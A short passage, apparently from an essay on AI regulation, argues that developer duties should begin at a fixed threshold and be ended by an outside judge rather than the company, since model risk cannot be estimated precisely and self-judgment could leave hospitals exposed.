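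AI developers can copy the arrangement but not the numbers, because nobody can estimate the risk from a model anywhere near that well. A fixed line would determine when a duty begins, and somebody outside the company would judge when it ends. Under the rewritten threshold, a badly drawn line would restrict the developer's sales for a few months. If the company itself judged whether the duty began, a mistake could leave hospitals exposed, and nobody would be obliged to check the decision again.
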